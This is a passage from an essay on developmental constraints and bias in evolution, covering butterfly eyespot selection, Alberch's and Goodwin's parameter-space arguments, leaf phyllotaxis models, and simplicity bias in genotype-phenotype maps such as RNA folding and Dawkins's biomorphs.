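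Niklas and Mitchison do not contradict each other. The plant has very few patterns available, which constrains its form. The plant loses little or no light from this limit, so it need not constrain adaptation. Niklas denied that there was a constraint because he was looking for a loss of performance.

Stephens and Krebs made the same assumption when they replied to Gould and Lewontin that without a design hypothesis there would be no basis for postulating any constraint. That is reasonable for their own kind of constraint but, as Amundson points out, false for constraints on form. An embryologist can learn which patterns of digits a limb can produce by studying how limbs develop, without knowing which pattern would be best.

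A constraint on form limits adaptation only if selection would have favoured one of the missing forms, and this is often impossible to check. The upper part of a vertebrate's limb has a single bone. Development probably cannot produce two side by side, but nobody knows whether a mole or a bat would be better off with two. An animal can therefore be well adapted even if its form is constrained, but much of the quarrel consisted of mistakenly treating good adaptation as evidence against constraints, or constraints as evidence of poor adaptation. The confusion was evident even at a 1981 conference on evolution and development. According to a group report that Amundson quotes, whenever someone there mentioned a "constraint", someone else called it an "evolutionary opportunity".

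### Pulling eyespots apart

Breeding experiments can show directly whether development limits a change. The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has rows of eyespots on its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold ring. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compared two features of these spots, their size and their colour composition (how much of the spot is black rather than gold).

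The eyespots on a butterfly resemble one another in both size and colour. Across individuals, the correlation between two spots was 0.52 for size (2,254 females) and 0.42 for colour (1,056 females). The genetic correlations were also similar, at 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour, with overlapping margins of error. One would expect from these figures that size and colour would respond to selection in much the same way.

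The researchers bred some lines for change in the same direction, such as two large spots or two black ones, and others for change in opposite directions, such as one large and one small. They bred two lines for each combination. In each generation they measured about 200 females per line and mated the 35 to 40 most extreme with randomly chosen males. After ten generations they compared the results with unselected lines.

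The rates below are averages over the lines and both eyespots. A rate of 0.14 means a line moved by 14 percent of the total selection the breeders had applied.

| Feature | Both spots selected in the same direction | Spots selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Colour composition | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Selection could change the sizes of the two spots in opposite directions about as easily as in the same direction, and the lines soon contained combinations of large and small spots that were absent from the starting population. Selecting for both spots to become blacker, or both more golden, shifted their colour by two to three standard deviations, but selecting for one to become blacker and the other more golden had almost no effect.

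Allen and colleagues explain this by how the spots develop. Cells at the centre of each future eyespot send out a chemical signal, and its strength largely determines the spot's size. Each spot has its own centre, so one signal can change without the others. The colours depend on how strong the signal must be to turn the surrounding cells black or gold, and this threshold seems to be shared across the wing. To test this, the researchers pierced the wings of pupae where no eyespot normally forms, which produces an extra eyespot. Its colours differed between the lines bred for black and those bred for gold, so selection had evidently changed the wing tissue's response well beyond the two spots the breeders had measured.

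Size and colour also responded differently on the same wing. The experiment compared size on the forewing with colour on the hindwing, but selection for unequal spots on the forewing also separated the sizes of two hindwing spots by about two standard deviations. These were the same two spots whose colours did not separate under selection. Other species of the genus also have eyespots that differ in size on a single wing but much less in colour.

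The developmental explanation is good, but the experiment does not prove it. The laboratory stock may by chance have contained rare genetic variants that separate the sizes but no equivalent variants for colour. Past selection may also have tied the two features together in different ways. And a change that did not occur in ten generations might still be possible over a million years.

The Leiden researchers ran the size experiment for about 25 generations, and in 2002 they concluded that selection, rather than internal constraint, had mainly shaped the variety of eyespots. Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, rejects the choice between selection and constraint. Development generates all the variation that selection acts on, so when selection succeeds, the result also depends on development. In this case, selection could separate the sizes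 because each spot has its own signal. Salazar-Ciudad would also drop the word "bias", because it suggests a departure from equal variation in all directions, which no known form of embryonic development would produce. Comparing size with colour avoids this difficulty because it needs no assumption about what unbiased variation would look like.

A third experiment resembled the one on colour. According to Innovations Report's *Butterfly restrains Darwin*, the Leiden researchers tried to breed butterflies whose males developed more slowly than the females. Whenever they made the females develop faster, the males did too, and after eight generations the difference between the sexes had not changed.

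### What would count as evidence for a by-product

Gould and Lewontin's best biological example came from the German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher. Many clams, snails and other shelled animals have a pattern of diverging lines or chevrons, formed by ridges, grooves, colour or mineral structure. In most cases the pattern seems to be useless. Some clams with coloured chevrons live buried in sediment, and others cover the colours with an opaque outer layer. In other cases the pattern occurs only in odd or diseased individuals. A few species do use it, such as the heart-shaped clam *Corculum cardissa*, in which triangles of translucent shell let in light for algae that live inside. The pattern tends to vary less where it has a use, which is what we would expect if selection constrains it only where it is useful.

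This is much better than a plausible story, because colours on a buried shell cannot attract or deceive anything that hunts by sight. But the clam's ancestors may have lived in the open, and the colours would then be a relic of an old adaptation. Seilacher also did not know how the shell produces the pattern, although simple computer simulations could imitate it. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody could say which other feature of the shell made the chevrons unavoidable.

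More direct evidence comes from changing one feature and observing the other. Brain size in mice passes this test, since selection on body size alone changes brain size by about the amount that needed explaining. The reverse test is to select on the supposed by-product alone. If it changes independently, as eyespot size did, it is not a necessary side effect of the other feature. If it does not, as with eyespot colour, the two features are coupled, at least in that population. Coupling does not show which feature selection favoured in the past, or whether it favoured either. To determine that, we need to know how each affected survival and reproduction.

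By-product explanations can fail such tests too. Butterflies in the family that includes *Bicyclus* have fewer eyespots on their forewings than on their hindwings. One possible reason is that a resting butterfly's hindwing covers part of the forewing, leaving less room for visible spots. Chan, Ngan and colleagues examined 275 species in *Predation favours Bicyclus anynana butterflies with fewer forewing eyespots* (2021) and found that many have exposed areas of forewing without eyespots, so lack of room cannot be the general explanation. When they presented two forms of *Bicyclus anynana* to hungry mantises, the form with fewer forewing spots had the advantage.

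## Alberch and Goodwin: common forms as large regions of parameter space, 1980 to 1996

Raup's cube shows which shells geometry allows, but not how often development produces them. In the 1980s and early 1990s the biologists Pere Alberch and Brian Goodwin worked instead with a space whose axes are the quantities that control growth, such as how fast cells divide or how stiff a tissue is. Genes influence these quantities, so mutation moves an organism around in the space. A form that fills a large part of this space should arise often, whether or not it is useful.

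### Regions and borders

Alberch, who also co-wrote the 1985 definition of developmental constraint, wanted to know why animals fill only part of the space of conceivable shapes. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller describe his thought experiment in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*. A population mates at random for many generations, with as little selection as possible. If its members spread over most of the possible shapes, development does not limit them much. If they gather in separate clusters, development is responsible for the gaps.

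Alberch expected forms to cluster. In his view, genes give cells properties such as how strongly they stick together or how readily they move, and the cells then organise themselves into tissues and organs. In 1991 he drew a hypothetical map with two developmental parameters as its axes and six phenotypes, A to F, as its regions. Many combinations of the parameters give the same phenotype, so a parameter can change without any visible effect, but at a border a slight change produces a different phenotype. A phenotype with a larger region is more stable. A population's stability also depends on its position on the map, because mutation produces B more often in a population close to the border with B.

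This ties the size of a region to stability, and inferring frequency from size is a further step. Suppose the map is a square with sides of length 1, and each mutation moves an embryo by 0.01 in a random direction. One phenotype fills a square with sides of 0.6, which is 36 percent of the map, and another fills a square with sides of 0.3, which is 9 percent. If we pick points at random, we will find the first phenotype four times as often. It is also more stable, because on average about 2 percent of mutations lead out of the larger square and about 4 percent out of the smaller one. But two phenotypes can be equally frequent without being equally stable. A strip 0.9 long and 0.1 wide also covers 9 percent of the map, but about 7 percent of mutations lead out of it, because more of its area lies close to a border than in the small square.

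The area of a region also depends on the scale of the axes, as the amount of empty space in Raup's cube does. To choose the right scale, we would have to know how mutation moves the parameters. Stretching an axis does not change which regions touch, so predictions about which form is likely to follow which are safer than predictions about how common each form will be. Alberch tested a prediction of the first kind.

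### Toes lost in order

In the course of evolution, frogs have tended to lose the first toe, which corresponds to our big toe, and salamanders the fifth and fourth, at the opposite edge of the foot. In two papers from the 1980s, Alberch and Gale treated embryonic limb buds with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing, so that each foot formed from fewer cells. The treated frogs and salamanders mostly lost the same toes that their groups tend to lose in evolution. The loss of individual toe bones was less regular but also largely matched the evolutionary pattern.

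Frogs and salamanders form their toes in different orders, and in both groups the toes that form last are the first to disappear. This agrees with the Turing model, in which a smaller hand has room for fewer digits. Some mutations in cats keep cells dividing in the area where the last toes form, and these cats have extra toes, which also fits the model.

Selection on particular toes cannot explain which ones the treated embryos lost, since the drug acted within a single generation. Selection may still have started toe loss in nature, for example by favouring smaller animals. Many different mutations could have had the same effect as the drug, because changes in how cells divide, stick together or move can all reduce the number of cells in the limb bud. On Alberch's map, most ways out of a frog's five-toed region cross the same border. The experiment is good evidence for this, but it did not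 measure the size of any region, so it is not evidence that common forms have large ones.

Galis and colleagues objected that toes disappear in evolution because the embryo begins to form them and then destroys them. They argue that the five-toed pattern persists because the genes behind it also have other effects, so selection cannot easily change it. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller answer that this explains why toes are seldom lost, while Alberch had asked which toe goes first. They add that an embryo can also lose a toe it has begun to form if too few cells divide there, and that this would again affect the last toes to form most. This is a fair answer about the order of loss, but if embryos usually do destroy toe rudiments after forming them, colchicine reproduced the evolutionary result by a different process.

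Alberch found further support in malformed animals, which he called natural monsters. One-eyed and two-headed animals take much the same form in several species. Selection works strongly against them, so it cannot be the reason the same few malformations recur.

But Alberch (1991), in *Del gen al fenotipo*, proposed that selection had acted on whole developmental systems early in the evolution of multicellular life. He thought the few that survived combined stability with the capacity to vary, and had remained fixed since the Cambrian. If he was right, selection helped determine how parameter space is divided among forms, and the size of a large region is not necessarily due to physics alone.

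### An alga with 26 parameters

Goodwin made the stronger claim that the size of a form's region of parameter space can explain how widespread the form is in nature. His main example was *Acetabularia acetabulum*, a single-celled Mediterranean alga with a stalk 3 to 5 centimetres long and a cap up to a centimetre wide. As the stalk grows, it produces rings of branches, called whorls, which it later sheds. If someone cuts off the cap, the cell grows a new one by the same sequence of steps.

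Goodwin, in *Morphogenesis and Evolution*, describes a model of this regrowth with three components: an elastic cell wall, a thin shell of cytoplasm inside it, and a liquid-filled vacuole that presses outward. The cytoplasm contains a network of filaments, the cytoskeleton, whose stiffness depends on calcium. Where free calcium happens to rise, the cytoplasm softens, so the pressure stretches it further, and the stretching releases more calcium. Above about 5 micromoles per litre, more calcium makes the cytoplasm stiffer again. This stiffening and the diffusion of calcium limit the feedback. Stretched cytoplasm also softens the wall next to it, and the wall grows there. The result is an instability like Turing's, but it comes from mechanics and calcium instead of two reacting substances.

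The simulation began with a uniform dome. Calcium concentrated at the top, and the dome grew into a tip. The peak then gave way to a ring of high calcium a short distance from the tip, and the tip flattened. Goodwin's group had often seen living algae flatten just before forming a whorl and had never understood why. After a small disturbance, the ring broke up into separate peaks, arranged like the branches of a whorl. With further growth the ring collapsed, the tip became conical again, and another ring formed later, much as a living stalk produces one whorl after another. Harrison and colleagues had observed the same sequence of calcium patterns in the living alga in 1988, although their probe detected calcium bound to membranes, while the model describes free calcium.

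The model did not grow an actual whorl, because the simulation broke down at the scale of single branches. It did not grow a cap either, only a much less flat swelling at the end of the stalk. No experiment had yet established the assumed effect of the cytoplasm on the wall.

Goodwin counted 26 parameters in the model and thought that several hundred genes might influence them. He said he did not know how much of the parameter space leads to this sequence of forms. But his group had found suitable values easily and could change most of them without much effect, so he conjectured that the region was large. In that case, he argued, many related species should share a basic form, as they do in the order that includes *Acetabularia*. This order has about 20 living species and a fossil record of some 570 million years, and all of its species have a stalk with side branches, mostly in whorls.

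Goodwin also thought that the whorls of *Acetabularia* were useless. In seawater with little calcium the alga grows without whorls, and when calcium returns to normal it still makes a cap and reproduces. He concluded that it produces whorls because they are "natural".

Nobody had measured the region, and the ease of finding good values is a poor substitute for measuring it, because Goodwin's group had deliberately set the parameters in the range where patterns can form, with a spacing small enough to fit the growing tip. Changing one parameter at a time is not a good test either. Suppose each of the 26 parameters works over 90 percent of its plausible range, whatever the values of the others. Then 0.9^26, or about 6.5 percent, of all combinations work. If each works over half its range, the share is 0.5^26, or about one in 67 million. Yet someone who started from a working combination and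 varied one parameter would still find that half of its values worked. Goodwin would also have needed to compare the region's volume with the volumes of the regions that produce rival forms. Later researchers did measure such volumes for a model of leaf shape.

Even if whorls occupy a large region of parameter space, that may not be why they are widespread. The species in this order are related, so they may all have whorls because their common ancestor did. The useless whorls of *Acetabularia* may also be left over from ancestors that needed them. Goodwin notes that in most of these species the side branches carry the reproductive cysts, and that *Acetabularia* belongs to the minority that uses a cap instead.

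### Magnetic drops and the 137.5-degree angle

Goodwin's most ambitious example was phyllotaxis, the arrangement of leaves on a stem, which has three main patterns. Grasses produce single leaves on alternate sides of the stem. Maples and mints produce two or more leaves at the same height. In the third pattern, the Fibonacci spiral, successive leaves are on average 137.5 degrees apart, and the numbers of spirals visible in each direction are usually neighbours in the Fibonacci series, such as 5 and 8.

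The physicists Stéphane Douady and Yves Couder obtained the same spirals without a plant. In *Phyllotaxis as a Dynamical Self Organizing Process, Part I* (1996), they describe dropping magnetic fluid at regular intervals into the centre of an 8-centimetre-wide dish of silicone oil. A magnetic field pulled the drops towards the edge and made them repel one another. Each new drop slid off a small bump in the middle towards the largest gap that the earlier drops had left. The drops stood for young leaves, which form near the tip of a shoot and move away from it as the shoot grows.

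The pattern depended on one number, G = VT/R. V is the drops' outward speed, T is the time between drops, and R is the radius of the zone within which they can still shift sideways. When G was about 1, each drop went to the side opposite the last one, as leaves do in grasses. When G was just below 0.7, the angle between successive drops was 150 degrees and they formed a spiral. When G was about 0.1, the angle was 139 degrees, with 5 spirals in one direction and 8 in the other.

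A short calculation shows why the alternating pattern fails. Near the tip of a shoot growth is exponential, so between one new leaf and the next, every older leaf's distance from the centre increases by the same factor x, and G = ln x. Suppose successive leaves are on opposite sides, and a new one forms at distance 1 from the centre. The previous leaf is on the other side at distance x, so it is 1 + x away from the new one. The leaf before that is on the same side at distance x², so it is x² − 1 away. If x is less than 2, this older leaf is nearer and pushes the new leaf off the line, to the left or the right, and a spiral begins. The critical value is G = ln 2, about 0.69, which is close to the experimental value. The direction of the first push is random, and stems with left-handed and right-handed spirals are in fact equally common.

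Douady and Couder also simulated the process on a computer, which let them reach much lower values of G. At low values, several angles are stable. When they started from G = 1 and lowered it to 0.01, the angle settled at 137.5 degrees. When they started from 0.3 and lowered it to the same value, the angle settled at 99.5 degrees, which is rare in plants. Only one series of patterns is continuous from large G to small G, and along it the angle alternates between values above and below 137.5 degrees, with smaller and smaller swings.

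A shoot normally follows this series because it starts at a large G. Douady and Couder (1996) explain in *Phyllotaxis as a Dynamical Self Organizing Process, Part III* that a new tip consists of only a few cells, while a young leaf cannot be smaller than a certain size, so the first leaves are large compared with the tip. As the tip grows, the ratio falls. On this account, Fibonacci spirals are common because of the route that shoots take through the parameter space, whatever share of that space the spirals occupy.

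The simulations gave the same set of patterns with several laws of repulsion and several patterns of growth, so the details hardly matter as long as new leaves form far from recent ones. An experiment with magnetic drops can therefore explain something about leaves, but for the same reason it cannot identify the mechanism that plants use.

### Why most plants have spiral leaves

In his 1994 book *How the Leopard Changed Its Spots*, Goodwin stated that over 80 percent of some 250,000 species of higher plant have spirally arranged leaves. He suggested in *Morphogenesis and Evolution* that this might be mainly due to the sizes of the attractors for the three patterns of leaf arrangement. If all three serve a plant about equally well, selection favors none of them, and the number of species with each pattern reflects how probable the pattern is. This is a frequency-bias argument about real species,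 and he could have tested it by comparing the percentage of species with each pattern to the percentage expected from the size of its attractor.

He had only one set. In a review of *How the Leopard Changed Its Spots*, Korthof (1998) points out that the book has no table of predicted and observed patterns, so readers cannot tell whether the model predicts arrangements that plants lack or misses some that they have. Korthof also could not find a source for the 80 percent figure.

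Douady and Couder, whose model Goodwin cited, had not calculated the sizes of any attractors. It is also unclear whether to count the growth conditions that allow a pattern or the starting arrangements that lead to it under given conditions. In their simulations, identical conditions could produce opposite pairs from a symmetrical start or a spiral from an asymmetrical one. Real plants can behave similarly. In 1935 Mary and Robert Snow slit the growing tip of a willowherb, a plant with paired leaves, and in one case the two halves grew into separate stems with spiral leaves. But seedlings do not start from random arrangements. Many have two seed leaves directly opposite each other, so the share of random starts that lead to a spiral would not show what seedlings do.

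Even a good match between predicted and observed percentages would be hard to interpret, because species are not independent draws. Thousands of grass species have alternating leaves, probably because they inherited them from a common ancestor. If the first grasses had had spiral leaves, the share of spiral species today would probably be higher, even though the regions of parameter space would be the same size.

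Korthof also objected that genes determine the properties of a plant's cells, and so at least indirectly the pattern. Goodwin had never denied that genes set the parameters. He complained, and repeated in *Biology Is Just a Dance* (1996), that people assume genes cause a form because they can alter it. He was right that a list of genes doesn't explain why a ring of calcium breaks up into peaks. But Korthof's objection is much stronger against Goodwin's claim about frequencies, because if genes set the parameters, selection can move a plant from a large region of parameter space into a small one. The change in the parameters need not be large. For example, the plant hormone gibberellin can switch ivy from spiral leaves back to alternating ones.

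The three patterns would therefore have to be almost equal in fitness. Suppose spirals occupy 80 percent of the parameter space and the other patterns 20 percent, and the effective population size is 10,000. Under the long-run formula from Manrubia and colleagues, an advantage of only about 0.007 percent would then make the other patterns as likely as spirals. No comparison of the fitness of leaf patterns is nearly that precise. A fitter pattern might still fail to evolve if mutation seldom produces it from existing plants.

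The limited evidence suggests that the differences are modest. Niklas had found that a plant can make up for a poor leaf pattern by changing the tilt or spacing of its leaves. Godin, Golé and Douady (2019), in *Phyllotaxis*, add that in simulations where 137.5 degrees gives the best light, many other angles are just as good. Leaves also turn towards the light after they form, and many plants with leaves directly above one another survive well. This makes Goodwin's assumption of rough equality plausible, at least for light, but his argument needs much more than that. He conceded in *Biology Is Just a Dance* that the difficulty was connecting the theory with biological evidence, and that most of the computer models were "still very abstract".

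### Is the angle itself an adaptation?

The frequency of spirals and the precision of their angle may have different explanations. In *The riddle of phyllotaxis* (2016), Okabe allowed that selection may have little to do with how common each pattern is, citing Goodwin's book. But Okabe argued that selection did adjust the angle. In one sunflower head, the angle averaged 137.513 degrees, with an uncertainty of 0.003 degrees.

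Okabe's explanation depends on what happens after the leaves form. As a stem lengthens, its leaves shift from a spiral into vertical rows, often 5, 8 or 13 of them. The number of rows can change as the shoot develops, and each change twists the stem. Okabe calculated the total burden of these changes on the plant for different starting angles and found that it is lowest at 137.5 degrees. This proposal is more specific than the old idea that the angle keeps leaves from shading one another. But it is still a calculation, and Okabe acknowledges that it is hard to test experimentally whether the angle is adaptive.

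Godin and colleagues think that the angle needs no such explanation, because it is a by-product of how leaves pack together. They represent young leaves as disks on the surface of a cylinder. Each new disk goes into the lowest free place, where it rests on two older ones. A line through the centres of the topmost disks zigzags around the cylinder. Suppose it has 5 upward segments and 3 downward ones. If the disks slowly become smaller relative to the cylinder, new disks begin to settle on the 5 upward segments, which are flatter, and each adds one downward segment. The line now has 5 upward segments and 3 + 5 = 8 downward ones. In the next round the 8 downward segments are flatter, so new disks settle on them and add 8 upward segments to the existing 5, making 13. Starting with one segment of each kind, the process runs through the Fibonacci numbers without any rule that specifies an angle.

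Early organs therefore restrict where later ones can go, an effect Godin and colleagues call canalization. In their simulations, the angle between two successive disks sometimes jumps because neighbouring disks appear in the wrong order. The average angle around the whole zigzag still approaches 137.5 degrees, and its possible range narrows as the number of spirals rises. With 34 and 55 spirals, the average must be between 21/55 and 13/34 of a full turn, or between 137.45 and 137.65 degrees. Much of the precision of a sunflower head therefore comes from its large number of florets.

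Okabe's case is stronger where there are few spirals. With only 1 and 2 spirals, packing allows any angle from about 128 to 180 degrees, but the angles botanists have measured at the tips of shoots fall in a much narrower range. Douady and Couder proposed an explanation for mature stems, where the angles are also surprisingly close to 137.5 degrees. A stem stretches after the leaves have taken their positions, so it shows fewer spirals than the crowded tip did but keeps the tip's more precise angle. That does not explain measurements made at the tip itself. Something else must narrow the angle there, which could be selection or a developmental process that the packing models leave out.

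The packing model also predicts when Fibonacci numbers should not appear. If the disks shrink quickly, they add upward and downward segments almost in turn, and the two numbers stay nearly equal. Godin and colleagues found such numbers in corn, strawberries and peace lilies, whose flowering parts widen rapidly from the stem. In simulations that varied both the starting angle and the rate of shrinking, Fibonacci patterns formed consistently when the starting angle was not too large and the disks shrank slowly. These results map a region of parameter space, and Goodwin never had such a map. To predict from it how many plants have Fibonacci spirals, one would still need to know how many shoots grow slowly enough to fall inside the region.

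## Counting the bias: genotype-phenotype maps from RNA to leaf shape, 1994 to 2026

Alberch and Goodwin argued from the sizes of regions they had not measured, but for RNA researchers could measure those sizes. An RNA molecule folds when some of its letters pair with others, and a computer program can predict which letters in a sequence will pair. In 1994 Peter Schuster and colleagues used such predictions to study how many sequences produce each fold, and found a few common folds and a great many rare ones.

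In *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2018) report that 5 percent of the folds account for 58 percent of the 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of 20 letters, based on a complete count. There are too many sequences of 55 letters to fold them all, but the researchers estimated from samples that about 0.1 percent of some 4 trillion folds account for three quarters of the sequences. About three quarters of the natural 55-letter molecules in a database of functional RNA also had folds from this small group.

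The fold probably still matters to selection, because it helps determine what the molecule does. Dingle, Schaper and Louis suggest that good enough folds are easy to find, and that selection then works on the details of the sequence. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) compared individual folds of 30-letter molecules. A fold's frequency among random sequences had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in the database, which contained only 17,603 of about 3 million possible folds. Repeated entries for the same molecule could exaggerate such a correlation, but removing clear repeats made little difference.

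In simulations by Schaper and Louis, a common fold beat a fitter, rarer one, and its higher arrival rate was only part of the reason. When mutations are rare, a population stays on one genotype for a long time and produces the same neighbouring genotypes repeatedly. If one of those neighbours has the common fold, that fold arises many times in quick succession. A single mutant with the 0.2 percent advantage they gave the common fold has only about a 0.4 percent chance of spreading, but a burst of mutants gives the fold many chances. At higher mutation rates the rarer fold did appear, but it lost more of its offspring to further mutations. A population that had settled on the common fold also could not reach the fitter one by a single mutation.

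Common phenotypes also tend to be robust, meaning that many mutations leave them unchanged. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, list this among the properties that genotype-phenotype maps share, and note that robustness rises with the logarithm of frequency. In the ten-bit map, too, each time a phenotype's frequency halves, one more of the ten possible mutations changes it. If B's two genotypes were placed at random, a mutation in one would produce the other about once in 1,000 times, instead of once in ten. Both properties could arise because some positions in the genotype do not affect the phenotype.

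### Random programs

We know which phenotypes in the ten-bit map have few constraints because we wrote the rules. For a real organism, we would like to predict this from the phenotype alone, and a theory from computer science offers a way to do so.

Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with M keys. The chance that it types a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/M^1,000, whether the string is 010101... or has no pattern. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, a short instruction to print "01" 500 times produces the first string. Johnston and colleagues write this instruction in 21 characters, so the chance of getting that string is at least 1/M^21. A string without a pattern has no such short program, so it remains about as unlikely as before.

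The Kolmogorov complexity of an output x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proved that, for a computer that can run any program, the probability of getting x from a random program is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. An output whose shortest program is ten bits longer is therefore about 1,000 times less likely.

A genome is not a program for a general-purpose computer, and most maps in biology can do only a narrow range of things. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for such maps:

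P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x)−b).

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input produces x. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x, and a is positive. Dingle and colleagues call the resulting pattern simplicity bias.

The argument starts by running the map on every possible input and listing the outputs with their probabilities. Standard coding methods can then give each output x, with probability P(x), a binary label of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so more frequent outputs get shorter labels. An output that occurs once in 1,024 draws gets a label of about 10 bits. Anyone who has the map can work out which output a label stands for, so the map and the label together describe x. The length of the shortest description of x, K(x), therefore cannot be much more than the length of the two combined. If the map is simple, K(x) is at most about log₂(1/P(x)), or equivalently, P(x) is at most about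 2^(−K(x)).

A frequent output has a short label and is therefore simple, but a simple output can still be rare. A perfectly square leaf has a short description, but leaf development may have hardly any way of producing one. On a general-purpose computer, a simple output cannot be rare, because its short description is itself a program that the computer can run. Levin's result therefore gives both a lower and an upper limit on an output's frequency, while the result for ordinary maps gives only an upper limit.

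Many outputs fall far below the limit, but relatively few inputs produce them. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains that these inputs are unusually simple, and simple inputs are scarce. For instance, there are fewer than 1,024 descriptions shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the roughly one million 20-bit inputs can have one. A random input is therefore likely to give an output fairly close to the limit, even if most outputs are far below it.

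The bound limits the frequency of each individual form, so it also does not imply that most organisms should be simple. If each complex form is 1,000 times rarer than each simple form, but there are a million times as many complex forms, a random genotype will nearly always produce a complex one.

### Measuring simplicity, and maps without it

No general method can compute K(x), so Dingle and colleagues replaced it with an estimate based on data compression. They count the new patterns a compression algorithm finds when reading a string forwards and when reading it backwards, average the two counts, and multiply the average by the logarithm of the string's length. A separate rule gives a string of 16 zeros a score of 4. The string 0101010101010101 scores 12, and 0001101001000101 scores 24.

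To apply this to RNA, they wrote each fold as a string of symbols for paired and unpaired letters and converted it to binary. They estimated a from the number of possible folds and the largest complexity score, without fitting it to the measured probabilities. For 55-letter sequences, a was 0.32, so every 10-point increase in complexity lowers the maximum frequency by a factor of about nine. The measured frequencies followed this limit well. They estimated b from a small amount of sampled data, although setting b to zero also gave a reasonable limit.

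For this to work, the map must be nonlinear, and its description must be short compared with the descriptions of its outputs. There must also be many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. Finally, the map should not produce many outputs that look complex but have short descriptions. A short program can generate the digits of π, for example, but a compression algorithm detects no pattern in them.

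Dingle and colleagues also built a map that fails the first condition. They filled a 32-by-32 grid with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied 32-bit strings by it, and turned each resulting number into a 1 or a 0 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but these frequent outputs were no simpler than the others. Specifying the grid takes 1,024 bits and specifying an output takes at most 32, so the grid can easily make a complicated output frequent. When they instead filled the grid by repeatedly shifting a simple first row, the frequent outputs were simple again. Strong bias alone is therefore not evidence of a preference for simplicity. This distinction also matters for neural networks, to which researchers later applied the bound.

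The term "simplicity bias" has different meanings in different papers. *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map* (Hamzi and Dingle, 2024) uses it for any general tendency of complex outputs to be rarer, for a maximum frequency that falls roughly exponentially with complexity, and for a maximum that falls at the predicted rate. A result may show bias in the loosest sense but not in the strictest. Hamzi and Dingle also note that a very short standard equation from chaos theory shows no simplicity bias in its most chaotic regime, so a short rule does not guarantee the effect.

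### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

Many proteins work in groups, and these groups are symmetrical much more often than they would be if all arrangements were equally likely. Johnston and colleagues studied how this could arise in a model that uses square tiles in place of proteins. A genome specifies which edges stick together, and the tiles assemble themselves into a flat shape.

In one set of simulations, selection favoured all shapes made of 16 tiles equally. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30 percent of the shapes that took over in the simulations. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but not why so many were symmetrical. A symmetrical shape can use the same kind of tile in several places, so the genome has to specify less.

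Among 34,287 real protein complexes, arrangements that need more different contact surfaces were rarer, much as in the model. Johnston and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the symmetry is mainly due to mutation rather than some undiscovered advantage. They concede that the close numerical agreement between model and data is probably partly due to chance, because the tile model is so simple. The case for mutation is good but less direct than for the tiles, because nobody has made all protein complexes equally fit.

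They expect the argument to be weakest for traits that depend on many genes and already vary a good deal in a population, because selection can then act without waiting for new mutations.

### Dawkins's biomorphs

Richard Dawkins introduced biomorphs in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how much selection can achieve by accumulating small changes. A biomorph is a branching line drawing that a computer makes from nine whole numbers, which serve as its genes. Eight of them set the directions and lengths of the branches, and the ninth sets the number of levels of branching. The user takes the place of natural selection by choosing which mutant breeds.

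In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs* (2024), Nora Martin, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis used the same biomorphs to study the supply of variation. They found that mutation is many orders of magnitude more likely to produce some biomorphs than others, and that the likely ones tend to have short descriptions.

The drawing rule shows how such a bias arises. If each of the eight branch genes can be any whole number from −3 to 3, and the ninth gene any from 1 to 8, there are 7^8 × 8, or about 46 million, genotypes. When the ninth gene is 1, the program draws a single vertical line whose length depends on only one of the branch genes. The other seven can have any value, so 7^7 = 823,543 genotypes produce the same line.

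If the ninth gene is 2, the line forks into a Y. Three of the branch genes determine its shape, and the other five are free. The arms of the Y are mirror images, so the sign of the sideways gene makes no difference either. A typical Y therefore has 2 × 7^5 = 33,614 genotypes. Each further level of branching adds detail to the drawing and leaves fewer genes free. The next level brings in two more genes, which leaves 2 × 7^3 = 686 genotypes for a typical shape. By the fifth level all eight genes matter, and a shape may have only two genotypes, about 1/400,000 as many as the line.

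Martin, Camargo and Louis also simulated evolving populations. Moderately fit biomorphs that arose often could take over instead of much fitter ones that arose rarely, as the common folds had done in RNA.

A population of Y-shaped biomorphs shows how large this effect can be. Lowering the ninth gene by one always turns a Y into a line. Raising it by one adds a level of branches, but their shape depends on two genes that had no effect on the Y, and these can have 49 combinations of values. So every Y can become the line through such a mutation, but only one Y in 49 can become a given three-level shape. If mutations are rare and the line is 0.1 percent fitter than the Y, a given three-level shape must be about 5 percent fitter than the Y to be equally likely to take over, averaged over all the Y's genotypes.

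Srivastava and colleagues point to another obstacle for biomorphs. Each mutation changes a gene by only one unit, which makes fitter forms harder to reach because a population may have to pass through several intermediate values of the gene, some of which may be less fit.

These examples concern the chance of getting from one form to another, which has a separate bound. It uses K(y|x) instead of K(x), where K(y|x) is the extra information needed to describe the new form y given the old form x. A mutation should thus be more likely to produce a form that is simple or resembles its parent. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested this on five models, including one of how ringed seals' teeth develop. The expected pattern appeared in all of them except perhaps a simplified model of protein folding, but the bound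 rarely passed all three of their increasingly strict tests. The bound is useful when we know nothing about the map, but measuring the transitions directly is more accurate if we can mutate the organism or a good model of it.

### The history of leaves

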